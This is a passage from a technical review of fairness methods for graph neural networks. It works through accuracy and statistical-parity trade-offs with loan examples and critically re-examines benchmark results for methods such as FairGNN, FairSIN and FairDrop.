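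For a bank that cares only about its decisions, this is a strong argument against filtering, because the best fair classifier uses all the information and adjusts the decisions at the end. But this adjustment requires accurate scores and each applicant's group when the decision is made, so a bank that doesn't know applicants' gender, or may not use it, can't set separate thresholds.

### One feature with two signals

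The cost of withholding the group appears most clearly when one feature carries both signals. Suppose half of the bank's applicants are women and half of each group would repay, so the base-rate bound requires no mistakes. Years in the current job depend on both gender and repayment:

- women who default have 2 years,
- women who repay have 6 years,
- men who default have 6 years,
- men who repay have 10 years.

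A second feature, steady income, matches the label for 70% of people in every category.

Half of all applicants have 2 or 10 years, and the classifier gets all of them right. For those with 6 years, it has to rely on income, which gives the correct answer 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%, but it approves 65% of men and 35% of women.

| Features the classifier uses | Accuracy | ΔSP |
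|---|---|---|
| income and years | 85% | 30 |
| income only (years masked) | 70% | 0 |
| income, years and gender | 100% | 0 |

Masking the years costs 15 points. A cleverer filter can't do better without knowing gender. Let D be the approval rate of repaying men minus that of defaulting women, and E the approval rate of repaying women minus that of defaulting men. Then

- accuracy = ½ + (D + E)/4,
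- men's approval rate − women's approval rate = (D − E)/2.

Parity requires D = E. The two categories in E both have 6 years, so only income separates them, and E can't exceed 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. D + E is therefore at most 0.8, and the highest possible accuracy is ½ + 0.8/4 = 70%.

Adding gender as an input solves the problem, because women with 6 years repay and men with 6 years default. The shift in *FairProp* has the same effect, because subtracting the group averages (4 for women and 8 for men) leaves every defaulter at −2 and every repayer at +2.

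*Fairness-Aware Graph Filter Design* (Kose, Shen and Mateos, 2023) examined how far the two signals, region and working field, overlap in the small Pokec graphs. The edges of a graph define a set of patterns, some of which vary slowly from neighbour to neighbour and some quickly. Any quantity attached to the nodes is a weighted sum of these patterns. For both region and working field, most of the weight is on slow patterns, but a few patterns have much more weight in region than in working field.

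Kose and colleagues shrink only the patterns that contribute most to the correlation between region and the graph. Suppose four patterns contribute 9, 1, 1 and 1. Cutting the first by eight-ninths lowers the total from 12 to 4. Spreading that shrinkage evenly, by cutting each pattern by two-ninths, lowers the total only to about 9.3.

On Pokec-z, applying this filter to the features before a GCN lowered ΔSP from 6.8 to 1.2 and accuracy from 66.5% to 66.3%. On Pokec-n, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.9%, and the filtered network had a ΔSP of 2.7. How much ΔSP improved on Pokec-n is uncertain because the paper reports identical fairness figures and standard deviations for the plain network on both graphs. The small losses in accuracy still suggest that most of the signal about region in Pokec can be separated from the signal about work. However, the filter needs everyone's region to find the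 patterns.

On German, the overlap also seems modest, since Wang and colleagues removed most of ΔSP by masking four columns and lost little AUC.

### Filters that remove too much

Kose and colleagues also describe the limiting case, a filter that multiplies every pattern by zero. This removes all information, including any correlation with the sensitive attribute, so everyone gets the same prediction and ΔSP is zero.

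By Sasaki's counts, such a filter can be at most 62.4% accurate on Bail, while a classifier with perfect information could satisfy parity there with an accuracy of up to 96.3%. On YAGO the two figures are 51.9% and 99.6%. Fairness doesn't require a filter to lose the accuracy between these figures. The avoidable loss is smaller in practice because real features don't allow perfect prediction, but a low ΔSP doesn't show how much of this accuracy a filter has lost.

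The last step in the census experiment, raising the adversary's weight from 5 to 50, seems to have removed too much information. It lowered ΔSP by 0.4 points and raised the lower bound on the sum of error rates by the same amount, but the actual sum rose by 6.5 points.

*FairProp* also reports tests in which the network predicts a number instead of a label. On German, the plain network's average predictions for the two groups differed by 0.089, and its average error was 0.404. Equalising the groups' average representations removed the difference but raised the error to 0.481. Adding a different constant to each group's predictions would also have removed the difference and raised the error by at most 0.045, so at least 0.03 of the increase was avoidable. Allowing a small difference between the representations recovered part of the loss. On both Pokec graphs, exact equalisation left the error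 almost unchanged.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a version of their bound for filters that clean the representation. It replaces ΔSP with the total variation distance between the groups' representations, which is the largest difference between the groups that any yes-or-no test on the representation could show. The classifier's prediction is one such test, so the distance is never smaller than ΔSP. A bank that would accept a ΔSP of 10 points still faces the full base-rate bound if its filter removes every trace of gender.

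### What processing can and cannot add

Yang and colleagues credit FairSIN's gains in accuracy to the neighbourhood information it adds. A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what this can mean. Let y be the label, x the available data and z anything computed from x, perhaps with some random noise. Then z can't contain more information about y than x does:

I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y),

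where I is mutual information. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the corresponding statement about accuracy for two classes, which is that the best possible classifier on z makes at least as many mistakes as the best possible classifier on x.

A masked table or a thinned graph is a z of this kind. Filtering can't raise the best achievable accuracy, but that accuracy can stay the same if the removed part adds no information about the label beyond what the rest provides. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that filtering will "unavoidably lead to the loss of useful non-sensitive information".

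The inequality applies only when the processing uses nothing beyond x. In the example with 2, 6 and 10 years, FairProp's shift raises the best accuracy from 85% to 100% because it uses gender, which the plain classifier didn't have. FairSIN-G also uses the sensitive attribute when it gives more weight to edges between groups.

FairSIN-F is a purer case, because its trained estimator uses only the person's own row. The new row can't contain more information about the label than the old one, and it may contain less. Suppose the estimator's only input is years in the job, and it predicts the average for a typical cross-group neighbour. Someone with 2 years must be a woman, so the prediction is the men's average, 8. Someone with 10 years must be a man, so the prediction is the women's average, 4. Someone with 6 years is equally likely to be either, so the prediction with the smallest squared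 error is 6.

| Years in the job | Estimator's prediction | New value, δ = 1 | New value, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 18 |

At δ = 1, the gap between the group averages falls from 4 to 2, but a classifier can still recover the original years from the new values. At δ = 2, the gap is zero because everyone has the same value, so neutralisation has removed all the information in the column, as masking would. Real rows have many columns and won't become identical this easily, but a method described as "adding" can still lose information in this way.

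Removing information can still improve accuracy, because no real classifier is the best possible one. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes whose features follow bell curves around different averages, and a classifier that assigns each case to the nearer average. The classifier must estimate these averages from labelled examples, and every irrelevant dimension adds noise to the estimates. They prove that, when both classes have the same number of examples, discarding dimensions while keeping the whole difference between the classes lowers the approximate error for any finite number of examples.

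The gain can be substantial when there are few examples per class. Yang and colleagues' version of Pokec-n has 266 features. If the classes in data with that many features are far enough apart for the best possible accuracy to be 84.1%, Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives an accuracy of 79.0% with 250 examples per class. Reducing the data to 50 dimensions that keep the class difference raises this to 82.9%. With 25,000 examples per class, accuracy is about 84.1% with or without the reduction.

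This helps filtering as much as neutralisation, because the processing in the theorem discards data. If sensitive dimensions are irrelevant to the label, removing them could make learning easier. A fair method's higher accuracy than the plain network is therefore not evidence that adding features is better than removing them.

Neutralisation may also improve accuracy by drawing on unlabelled data. FairSIN's estimator trains without labels on every user who has a cross-group neighbour. On the large Pokec-n, that is more than three times as many users as have both a label and a recorded attribute. The estimator can learn from them how people's features relate to those of their neighbours. For a user with no cross-group neighbours, it then combines the user's own features in a way that a classifier trained on few labels might not have learned. Turgeman and Tirer show that, in their setting,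 unlabelled examples are enough to learn a helpful reduction.

If easier learning explains FairSIN's gains, they should shrink as the number of labelled people grows. The gains could persist if the features added information about the label.

### When equal opportunity costs less

On Wikidata, a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 55.7 points and a ΔEO of zero. Enforcing equal opportunity therefore reduces accuracy much less than enforcing statistical parity when base rates differ a lot and the features predict the label well.

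Equalizing approval rates among people who would repay can also lower accuracy less than parity does when prediction is poor. In the earlier example, the men repay with probability 0.9 or 0.3 and the women all repay with probability 0.6. The most accurate policy approves 75% of the men who would repay and all of the women who would. Rejecting a quarter of the women at random closes that gap and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, half as much as parity would.

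The order can reverse if the groups differ in how predictable they are. If the men stay the same but half the women repay with probability 0.6 and half with 0.4, the most accurate policy approves the half of each group more likely to repay, so parity doesn't reduce accuracy. But this policy approves 75% of the men who would repay and only 60% of the women who would, and closing that gap lowers accuracy by about 1.9 points. Something similar may happen on the small Pokec-n, where the base-rate gap is only 3.3 points and Sasaki's plain GCN had a larger ΔEO (12.9) than ΔSP (7.9).

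Most filters are designed for parity. A designer who wants only equal opportunity could train the discriminator only on people with positive labels. On Wikidata, the network would then have to hide gender among politicians, but it could keep the difference between politicians and everyone else.

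## What large comparisons found about accuracy and fairness

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against rivals they had tuned themselves. Two benchmarks, from 2024 and 2025, compare many methods under common settings without proposing a new one. In both, some fairness methods match or exceed the accuracy of a plain GNN. The benchmarks differ in how often these methods make predictions fairer. Some of the lowest ΔSP values come from models that had learned very little.

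### Ten methods on seven graphs

In 2024, Yushun Dong and colleagues tested ten methods, four of which Dong had helped develop. Seven aim at fairness between groups: FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS, FairEdit, FairVGNN, FairWalk and CrossWalk, which steers random walks across group boundaries. The other three aim at individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar predictions.

The benchmark has five of the usual graphs and two new ones, AMiner-S and AMiner-L, which link researchers who have coauthored papers. In the new graphs, the task is to predict a researcher's main field, and the sensitive attribute is the continent of their institution. The GNN methods used a GCN backbone. For every method, Dong and colleagues kept the settings with the lowest validation loss and averaged three runs. Each table cell gives AUC, then ΔSP.

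| Graph | Plain GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairVGNN | FairWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 64.16, 10.4 | 69.47, 2.06 | 62.58, 2.48 | 71.19, 6.33 | 64.92, 0.60 |
| Pokec-n | 67.05, 14.7 | 68.51, 8.11 | 66.78, 2.42 | 70.14, 5.31 | 61.52, 0.29 |
| German | 67.36, 32.4 | 52.91, 14.2 | 62.94, 0.26 | 65.48, 3.13 | 54.05, 3.36 |
| Credit | 62.62, 20.6 | 56.73, 2.51 | 61.85, 12.5 | 68.81, 9.93 | 55.51, 6.20 |
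| Bail | 84.60, 8.54 | 92.87, 7.48 | 85.58, 7.88 | 84.74, 6.54 | 72.09, 4.67 |
| AMiner-S | 81.95, 7.28 | 86.23, 5.36 | 79.28, 3.25 | out of memory | 65.35, 3.06 |
| AMiner-L | 86.82, 6.75 | out of memory | 86.62, 5.86 | out of memory | 88.72, 4.28 |

Only four of the ten methods finished on every graph. EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on four graphs, so only German, Credit and Bail have results for every method.

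The five group-fairness methods that use a GNN produced 24 results. ΔSP was lower than the plain network's in all 24, while AUC was lower in 14 and higher in 10. These results are more favorable to filtering than Yang and colleagues' comparison, in which four such methods lost accuracy in 24 of 30 cases.

FairVGNN's result on Pokec-z is the most striking, with an AUC seven points above the plain GCN's and a much smaller ΔSP. Masking columns can't add information about the label, so the gain must come from easier learning or from a poorly trained baseline. The baseline does seem poorly trained. DeepWalk, which ignores the features, reached an AUC of 66.50 on the same graph, compared with the GCN's 64.16, and the GCN also reached 66.50 when Dong and colleagues reran it for the individual-fairness comparison. The two GCN figures differ by 2.3 points although each has a standard deviation of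 about 0.6, so the spread across three runs seems to understate the uncertainty.

On the German dataset, FairGNN's AUC fell to 52.91, so it ranked clients barely better than chance, but ΔSP was still 14.2, almost half its value without FairGNN. Accuracy doesn't reflect the lost ranking ability. It was 67.32 with FairGNN and 66.94 without, and approving everyone would give about 70.

On Credit, FairGNN had the highest accuracy of all the methods (79.91%) but an AUC of only 56.73. Either the accuracy or its reported standard deviation of 14.1 is probably wrong, because together they imply that at least one of the three runs was at least 88% accurate, far above any other result on this graph.

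FairWalk and CrossWalk had the lowest ΔSP on most graphs, and Dong and colleagues recommend them when fairness matters most. Neither method uses node features, so their usefulness depends on how well the edges predict the label. On Pokec-z, FairWalk matched the plain GCN's AUC and nearly eliminated ΔSP. On German and Credit, its AUC was only 54 to 56, and ordinary DeepWalk did no better overall. This supports Qian and colleagues' criticism that the edges in those two graphs contain little information about credit risk.

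The benchmark also measures how much better a model predicts for one group than for the other. On German, this difference was 2.9 points for the plain GCN and 17.1 for FairVGNN. FairVGNN gave men and women favourable predictions at similar rates, but its predictions were much less reliable for one group.

### Eight methods, four backbones and three stopping rules

In October 2025, Sasaki ran a larger comparison of seven methods and a plain network on nine graphs. FairGNN, NIFTY, FairSIN and FairGB change the training. FairGB does this by rebalancing the training data during training. FairDrop, undersampling and BIND change the data before training. Undersampling uses a smaller, more balanced set of people, and BIND removes the training nodes that contribute most to unfairness.

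The backbones are GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and H2GCN, a network designed for graphs whose neighbours often have different labels. The three stopping rules keep the training epoch with the best accuracy, the best F1 score, or the best value of

(accuracy + F1) − 0.5 × (ΔSP + ΔEO).

This makes 96 combinations per graph, each averaged over five runs with different data splits. The table gives accuracy, then ΔSP, for a GCN with the accuracy rule.

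| Graph | Plain GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairDrop | FairSIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 78.15, 3.81 | 78.29, 3.96 | 78.44, 4.69 | 77.99, 1.40 | 78.63, 4.85 |
| Bail | 91.28, 8.26 | 91.23, 7.26 | 90.87, 8.78 | 90.40, 7.60 | 91.15, 9.35 |
| Pokec-n, small | 66.53, 7.89 | 66.61, 4.50 | 66.79, 9.42 | 63.90, 7.84 | 67.07, 8.00 |
| Pokec-z, small | 68.58, 7.11 | 68.12, 3.00 | 68.64, 7.13 | 68.75, 10.58 | 68.88, 6.48 |
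| Pokec-n, large | 89.13, 2.59 | 84.78, 2.89 | 88.98, 3.84 | 85.22, 1.61 | 87.67, 3.14 |
| Pokec-z, large | 90.07, 6.32 | 87.64, 6.73 | 90.13, 6.43 | 89.14, 9.80 | 89.48, 6.21 |
| YAGO | 69.85, 24.40 | 66.54, 18.75 | 71.31, 23.08 | 61.61, 12.53 | 71.14, 22.14 |
| DBpedia | 54.85, 10.02 | 56.70, 13.91 | 59.11, 14.72 | 56.01, 7.10 | 59.95, 17.97 |
| Wikidata | 67.09, 2.01 | 66.50, 0.22 | 67.81, 5.38 | 66.69, 2.03 | 73.03, 21.06 |

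The four fairness methods lowered ΔSP in only 15 of these 36 cases. NIFTY and FairSIN usually raised both accuracy and ΔSP, while FairGNN and FairDrop more often lowered both. Only five cases combined higher accuracy with lower ΔSP than the plain network. FairSIN achieved this in two of them, on small Pokec-z and YAGO, but in all nine cases in Yang and colleagues' own tests.

The stopping rule may explain part of the difference from Dong and colleagues' result, because it is based on accuracy and ignores fairness. If the same rule also guided the choice of settings, the search would have favoured weak fairness penalties. Sasaki notes that FairSIN's original code uses a stopping rule that balances accuracy and fairness, so this table doesn't show FairSIN as its designers intended it.

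The best evidence for filtering here comes from FairGNN on the two small Pokec graphs, where it reduced ΔSP by 43% and 58% and changed accuracy by less than half a point. But undersampling did about as well on small Pokec-n, with an accuracy of 66.63 and a ΔSP of 3.72. Undersampling removes nothing from features, edges or representations, so a filter that can't beat it on a given graph is hard to justify.

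### How much depends on the method

For each graph, Sasaki calculated the correlation between accuracy and ΔSP across the combinations. A positive correlation means the more accurate models tended to be less fair. The correlation was 0.88 on YAGO, 0.84 on DBpedia and 0.67 on Wikidata, but only 0.38 and 0.30 on the small Pokec graphs and 0.23 on Credit. Bail and large Pokec-z showed no clear relation. On large Pokec-n the correlation was −0.33, so the more accurate models tended to be fairer.

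The relationship between accuracy and fairness also depends on the fairness measure. On Bail, accuracy was unrelated to ΔSP but had a correlation of −0.52 with ΔEO, meaning that more accurate models tended to treat people with a positive label more equally.

Sasaki also used Shapley values to divide the variation in the results among the three choices in the grid. A choice's Shapley value is the additional variation it explains, averaged over every order in which the choices could be added.

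| Graphs | Measure | Method | Backbone | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and Bail | accuracy | 53.9% | 43.7% | 2.4% |
| Credit and Bail | ΔSP | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| Pokec | accuracy | 78.0% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| Pokec | ΔSP | 84.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Knowledge graphs | accuracy | 46.6% | 9.3% | 44.2% |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔSP | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.4% |

On the knowledge graphs, the choice of when to stop training affected ΔSP almost as much as the choice of fairness method. The results of a comparison that uses a single stopping rule therefore depend on that rule as well as on the methods. The backbone had little effect on ΔSP on any dataset, but it strongly affected accuracy on Credit and Bail.

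### When lost signal passes for fairness

FairDrop has the lowest ΔSP on Credit, 1.40, but its accuracy of 77.99% is almost the same as the 77.9% from predicting that everyone will pay.

AUC is the natural check, but the labels "F1" and "AUC" appear to be swapped in Sasaki's main results. On Credit, a model that predicts payment for everyone has an F1 score of 87.6 and an AUC of 50. Every method's reported "AUC" there is between 87.4 and 87.7, while the "F1" scores range from 53 to 69. If the labels are swapped, FairDrop's AUC on Credit is 52.97, close to chance.

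Accuracy and F1 together also determine how many people received a positive prediction:

share predicted positive = (1 − accuracy)/(1 − F1) − share of positive labels.

The table applies this to the average results, with the labels corrected. A positive prediction means "will pay" on Credit and "politician" on Wikidata.

| Model | Credit: AUC | Credit: predicted positive | Credit: ΔSP | Wikidata: AUC | Wikidata: predicted positive | Wikidata: ΔSP |
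|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 50 | 100% | 0 | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| FairDrop | 53.0 | 99.5% | 1.4 | 59.4 | 97% | 2.0 |
| Undersampling | 66.5 | 98% | 2.2 | 68.4 | 86% | 19.5 |
| Plain GCN | 65.4 | 97% | 3.8 | 59.6 | 98% | 2.0 |
| FairGNN | 64.7 | 97% | 4.0 | 56.9 | 99% | 0.2 |
| NIFTY | 68.2 | 95% | 4.7 | 60.1 | 95% | 5.4 |
| FairSIN | 69.3 | 95% | 4.9 | 69.1 | 86% | 21.1 |

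On both graphs, ΔSP closely tracks the share of people who receive a negative prediction. A model that gives hardly anyone a negative prediction can't give one group many more of them than the other. These ΔSP values therefore mostly reflect how much each model's predictions varied from person to person.

ΔSP can be misleading on Wikidata, where labelling everyone a politician is 66.8% accurate and the plain GCN and FairGNN hardly improve on that. FairSIN reached 73.0% accuracy with a larger ΔSP of 21. Even a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 55.7, because the groups' base rates differ by that much, so much of FairSIN's larger ΔSP may come from having learned something about who is a politician. Its ΔEO of 13.7 is harder to excuse, because a perfect classifier would have a ΔEO of zero.

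The correlations on the knowledge graphs are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they seem. If some models fail to learn the task, they will have both lower accuracy and lower ΔSP than the models that learn it, even if no fairness method removed anything useful.

### Failed runs inside the averages

An average can also hide one or two runs that failed completely. Some of the variances Sasaki reports are very large. On large Pokec-n, FairDrop's five runs have an average F1 score of 63.07, and the reported variance gives a standard deviation of about 31.5 points. Four runs with an F1 of 78.8 and one with an F1 of zero would produce both figures. A model has an F1 of zero when it identifies no positive case correctly, for example because it predicts negative for everyone.

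The accuracy figures fit the same explanation. Four runs at about 88.6% accuracy and one at 71.6%, the accuracy of always predicting the negative label, would average 85.2%. FairDrop's average loss of 3.9 points on this graph would then come from losses of about half a point in each of four runs and about 17.5 points in the fifth.

Two failed runs probably account for most of FairDrop's apparent effect on YAGO, where ΔSP halves and accuracy falls by eight points. The averages and variances match three ordinary runs and two failures. The ordinary runs would have an accuracy of about 68% and a ΔSP of about 21, compared with 69.9% and 24.4 for the plain network. The failed runs would have an accuracy of about 52% and almost no gap in either ΔSP or ΔEO.

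This suggests that, in the benchmark, FairDrop reduced accuracy and improved fairness only slightly when training succeeded, and that training sometimes failed. Sasaki concludes that methods that change the data before training often improve fairness on knowledge graphs. Such failures may explain part of that improvement.

Failed models also do well in two common ways of summarising results. One, used by Sasaki, is to count how often each method is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other combination beats it on one measure without being worse on another. FairDrop has the highest count on all three knowledge graphs, but a model with a ΔSP of zero is hard to beat on both measures, however little it has learned.

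The other summary is a single score. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the distance from a perfect result,

√((1 − accuracy)² + ΔSP²),

with both quantities written as fractions. Applied to Sasaki's results on Wikidata, this gives 0.332 for a model that labels everyone a politician and 0.342 for FairSIN. Lower is better, so the model that has learned nothing wins. Reporting AUC and the share of positive predictions next to ΔSP would expose it.

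A method can lower ΔSP without using the sensitive attribute. InFoRM, one of the individual-fairness methods in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, penalises different predictions for similar people. On AMiner-S, it lowered ΔSP from 7.2 to 1.5, while AUC fell from 82.2 to 69.8. On Credit, however, it raised ΔSP from 20.5 to 26.0.

### FairGSE and false positives

In 2026, Ye, Lu and colleagues, in *FairGSE*, examined these near-constant predictions through the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label whom a model labels as positive. For a model that answers "positive" for everyone, this rate is 100%. These are their results on Credit with a GCN:

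| Method | AUC | False positive rate | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 74.1 | 46.0% | 14.6 |
| FairGNN | 70.3 | 46.5% | 8.6 |
| EDITS | 71.6 | 42.7% | 11.5 |
| FairVGNN | 70.8 | 90.7% | 3.1 |
| FairSIN | 72.0 | 99.8% | 0.5 |
| FairGSE | 74.5 | 41.5% | 5.1 |

FairSIN must have predicted that nearly every customer would pay, including 99.8% of those who didn't, which makes it useless to a lender as it stands. Ye and colleagues describe it as classifying nearly all customers as defaulters, but this seems backwards, because 78% of the labels are positive and only about 22% of the customers defaulted.

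FairSIN failed differently here than FairDrop did in Sasaki's benchmark. FairSIN's AUC of 72 shows that it kept most of the signal and could still rank clients by risk, but its scores had moved above the threshold of 0.5 for almost everyone. A lender could get useful decisions by raising the threshold, though ΔSP would probably rise too. FairDrop's AUC of 53 is close to chance, so no threshold would make its decisions useful.

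Ye and colleagues' method, FairGSE, keeps all the edges and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each. One part of its loss encourages high structural entropy, which occurs when the weight is spread evenly over people and much of it is on edges between groups. Another part keeps the representations similar to those from the original graph, so that the reweighting doesn't destroy useful structure.

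The theoretical support is doubtful. With r as the share of negative labels, H as the structural entropy and H_max as its maximum, the paper states for any classifier trained on the representations that

false positive rate ≤ r/(1 + r) + √(2(H_max − H)).

On Credit, r is 0.22, so the rate could be at most 18% if the entropy reached its maximum. But a classifier that labels everyone positive has a rate of 100% on every graph, so the inequality can't hold for all classifiers.

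On Credit, FairGSE lowered ΔSP by two-thirds and slightly reduced the false positive rate, but lost 0.6 points of accuracy. On Pokec-n, it raised accuracy from 69.7 to 71.1 and lowered ΔSP from 1.7 to 0.9. FairGNN reduced ΔSP on Credit by 41% with almost no change in the false positive rate, but its accuracy fell by 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

### Newer comparisons

Several 2026 comparisons include FairSIN. Its original results are the critics' main evidence that adding features works better than filtering, but other researchers haven't reproduced its improvement in both accuracy and fairness on Pokec-n with a GCN.

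| Source | Accuracy, plain GCN to FairSIN | ΔSP, plain GCN to FairSIN |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 68.55 to 69.34 | 3.75 to 0.57 |
| Sasaki, small version | 66.53 to 67.07 | 7.89 to 8.00 |
| Sasaki, large version | 89.13 to 87.67 | 2.59 to 3.14 |
| Ye and colleagues | 69.72 to 67.08 | 1.68 to 1.06 |
| *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* | 84.91 to 85.30 | 1.56 to 1.59 |

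In Ye and colleagues' tests, FairSIN lost 2.6 points on Pokec-n and 4.0 on Pokec-z. FairGNN, a filtering method, gained slightly on both. Most of these comparisons, though not Sasaki's, come from papers that propose a rival method, so the researchers had no special reason to tune FairSIN well.

The August 2026 tests in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* cover ten existing methods on five graphs, with ten runs each. Training gave more weight to errors on the rarer label, which discourages a model from giving everyone the same answer but lowers accuracy where one label dominates. On the Credit graph, every method was 57% to 73% accurate, below the 78% achieved by always predicting the more common label.

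FairGNN had the lowest ΔSP on Income (2.65), but its accuracy was 45.56%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Graphair, which alters the graph, was more accurate than the plain GCN on all five graphs and had a lower ΔSP on four. On Income, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 76.0% and ΔSP fell from 14.7 to 4.1. Altering the graph therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on a real network, though a better-tuned GCN might have narrowed the difference.

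FairDrop has a more favourable result in predicting missing citations, the task on which Spinelli and colleagues first tested it. *FairProp*, from October 2026, compares methods on this task and measures fairness by the gap between the average predicted probabilities for same-topic and cross-topic pairs. On the Cora graph, FairDrop had an AUC of 92.2 and a gap of 2.2 points, compared with 90.8 and 3.1 for the plain APPNP network. It was also better on both measures on Pubmed, and the gap was about the same on Citeseer.

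The methods that nearly eliminated the gap in those tests usually ranked links less well. On Cora, FairGP had a gap of zero but an AUC of 74.6. FairProp itself came closest to combining a small gap with a high AUC, at 0.3 points and 89.7.

Networks without any fairness method can differ from each other as much as fairness methods do. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tests ban prediction on Loveland and Koutra's graph of crowd workers, with education instead of language as the sensitive attribute. A GCN had an AUC of 74.8 and a ΔSP of 9.0, and GraphSAGE had 75.6 and 6.6. A GAT had a ΔSP of only 1.2, but its AUC was the lowest, at 70.0.

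### Running time and memory

Fairness methods that use a GNN generally take longer to train than a plain GNN. In Dong and colleagues' timings on Credit, EDITS and REDRESS were the slowest. EDITS optimises the whole graph, and REDRESS, an individual-fairness method, recalculates the similarity between every pair of people in every epoch. FairWalk and CrossWalk were slower than most GNN methods but added little to the time DeepWalk already needs.

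BIND was the slowest method in Sasaki's benchmark and finished within 24 hours only on the two small Pokec graphs. FairSIN took longer than the other methods that change the training, which Sasaki attributes to the step that modifies the graph, but it was the fastest of the fairness methods in Yang and colleagues' timings.

Memory use depends more on the backbone than on most of the fairness methods. The table gives Sasaki's figures in gigabytes, on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory.

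| Graph and backbone | Plain | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairSIN | FairGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GCN | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 19.8 |
| Credit, H2GCN | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 | incompatible |
| DBpedia, GCN | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 3.7 | out of memory |
| DBpedia, H2GCN | 21.3 | 19.9 | 30.2 | 9.4 | incompatible |

FairGNN and FairSIN can use less memory than the plain network because Sasaki tuned the size of each model separately. NIFTY needs more, presumably because it processes altered copies of the data as well as the original. On Wikidata, with 1.1 million people, even the plain GCN needed 33 gigabytes, and the fairness methods often had to use smaller hidden layers to fit in memory. Differences in accuracy on that graph may therefore partly reflect hardware limits.
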